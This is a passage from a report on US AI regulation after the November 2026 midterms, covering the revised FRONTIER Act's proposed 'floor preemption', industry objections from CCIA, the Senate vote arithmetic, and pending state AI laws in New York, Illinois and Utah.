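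The November midterms then changed who could set the terms. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

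A federal floor would deny free-market groups most of what they wanted from the bargain, because Illinois could keep its audits and another state could add a licence. Courts would also have to decide which laws count as "more protective". For example, if a state demanded faster reports about fewer kinds of incident, a company wouldn't know which rule applied until someone sued.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the change as another setback for the industry. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a panel on 1 December that preemption was not an end in itself and that the question was whether the country would have a harmonized approach. A floor would not create one, because states could still set stricter rules.

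The new Democratic majority would still need at least four Republicans, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Trump could also veto the result. Those Republicans would have little reason to vote for a bill unless its preemption helped companies, but a bill that preempts too much would lose the Democrats who opposed the June draft.

Congress had passed neither version by early December. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and any bill that hasn't passed expires when the new Congress meets in January. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia and Butler doubted Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year, and that Schruers questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

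New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session, this time as a senator. The White House has not withdrawn its objection to it.
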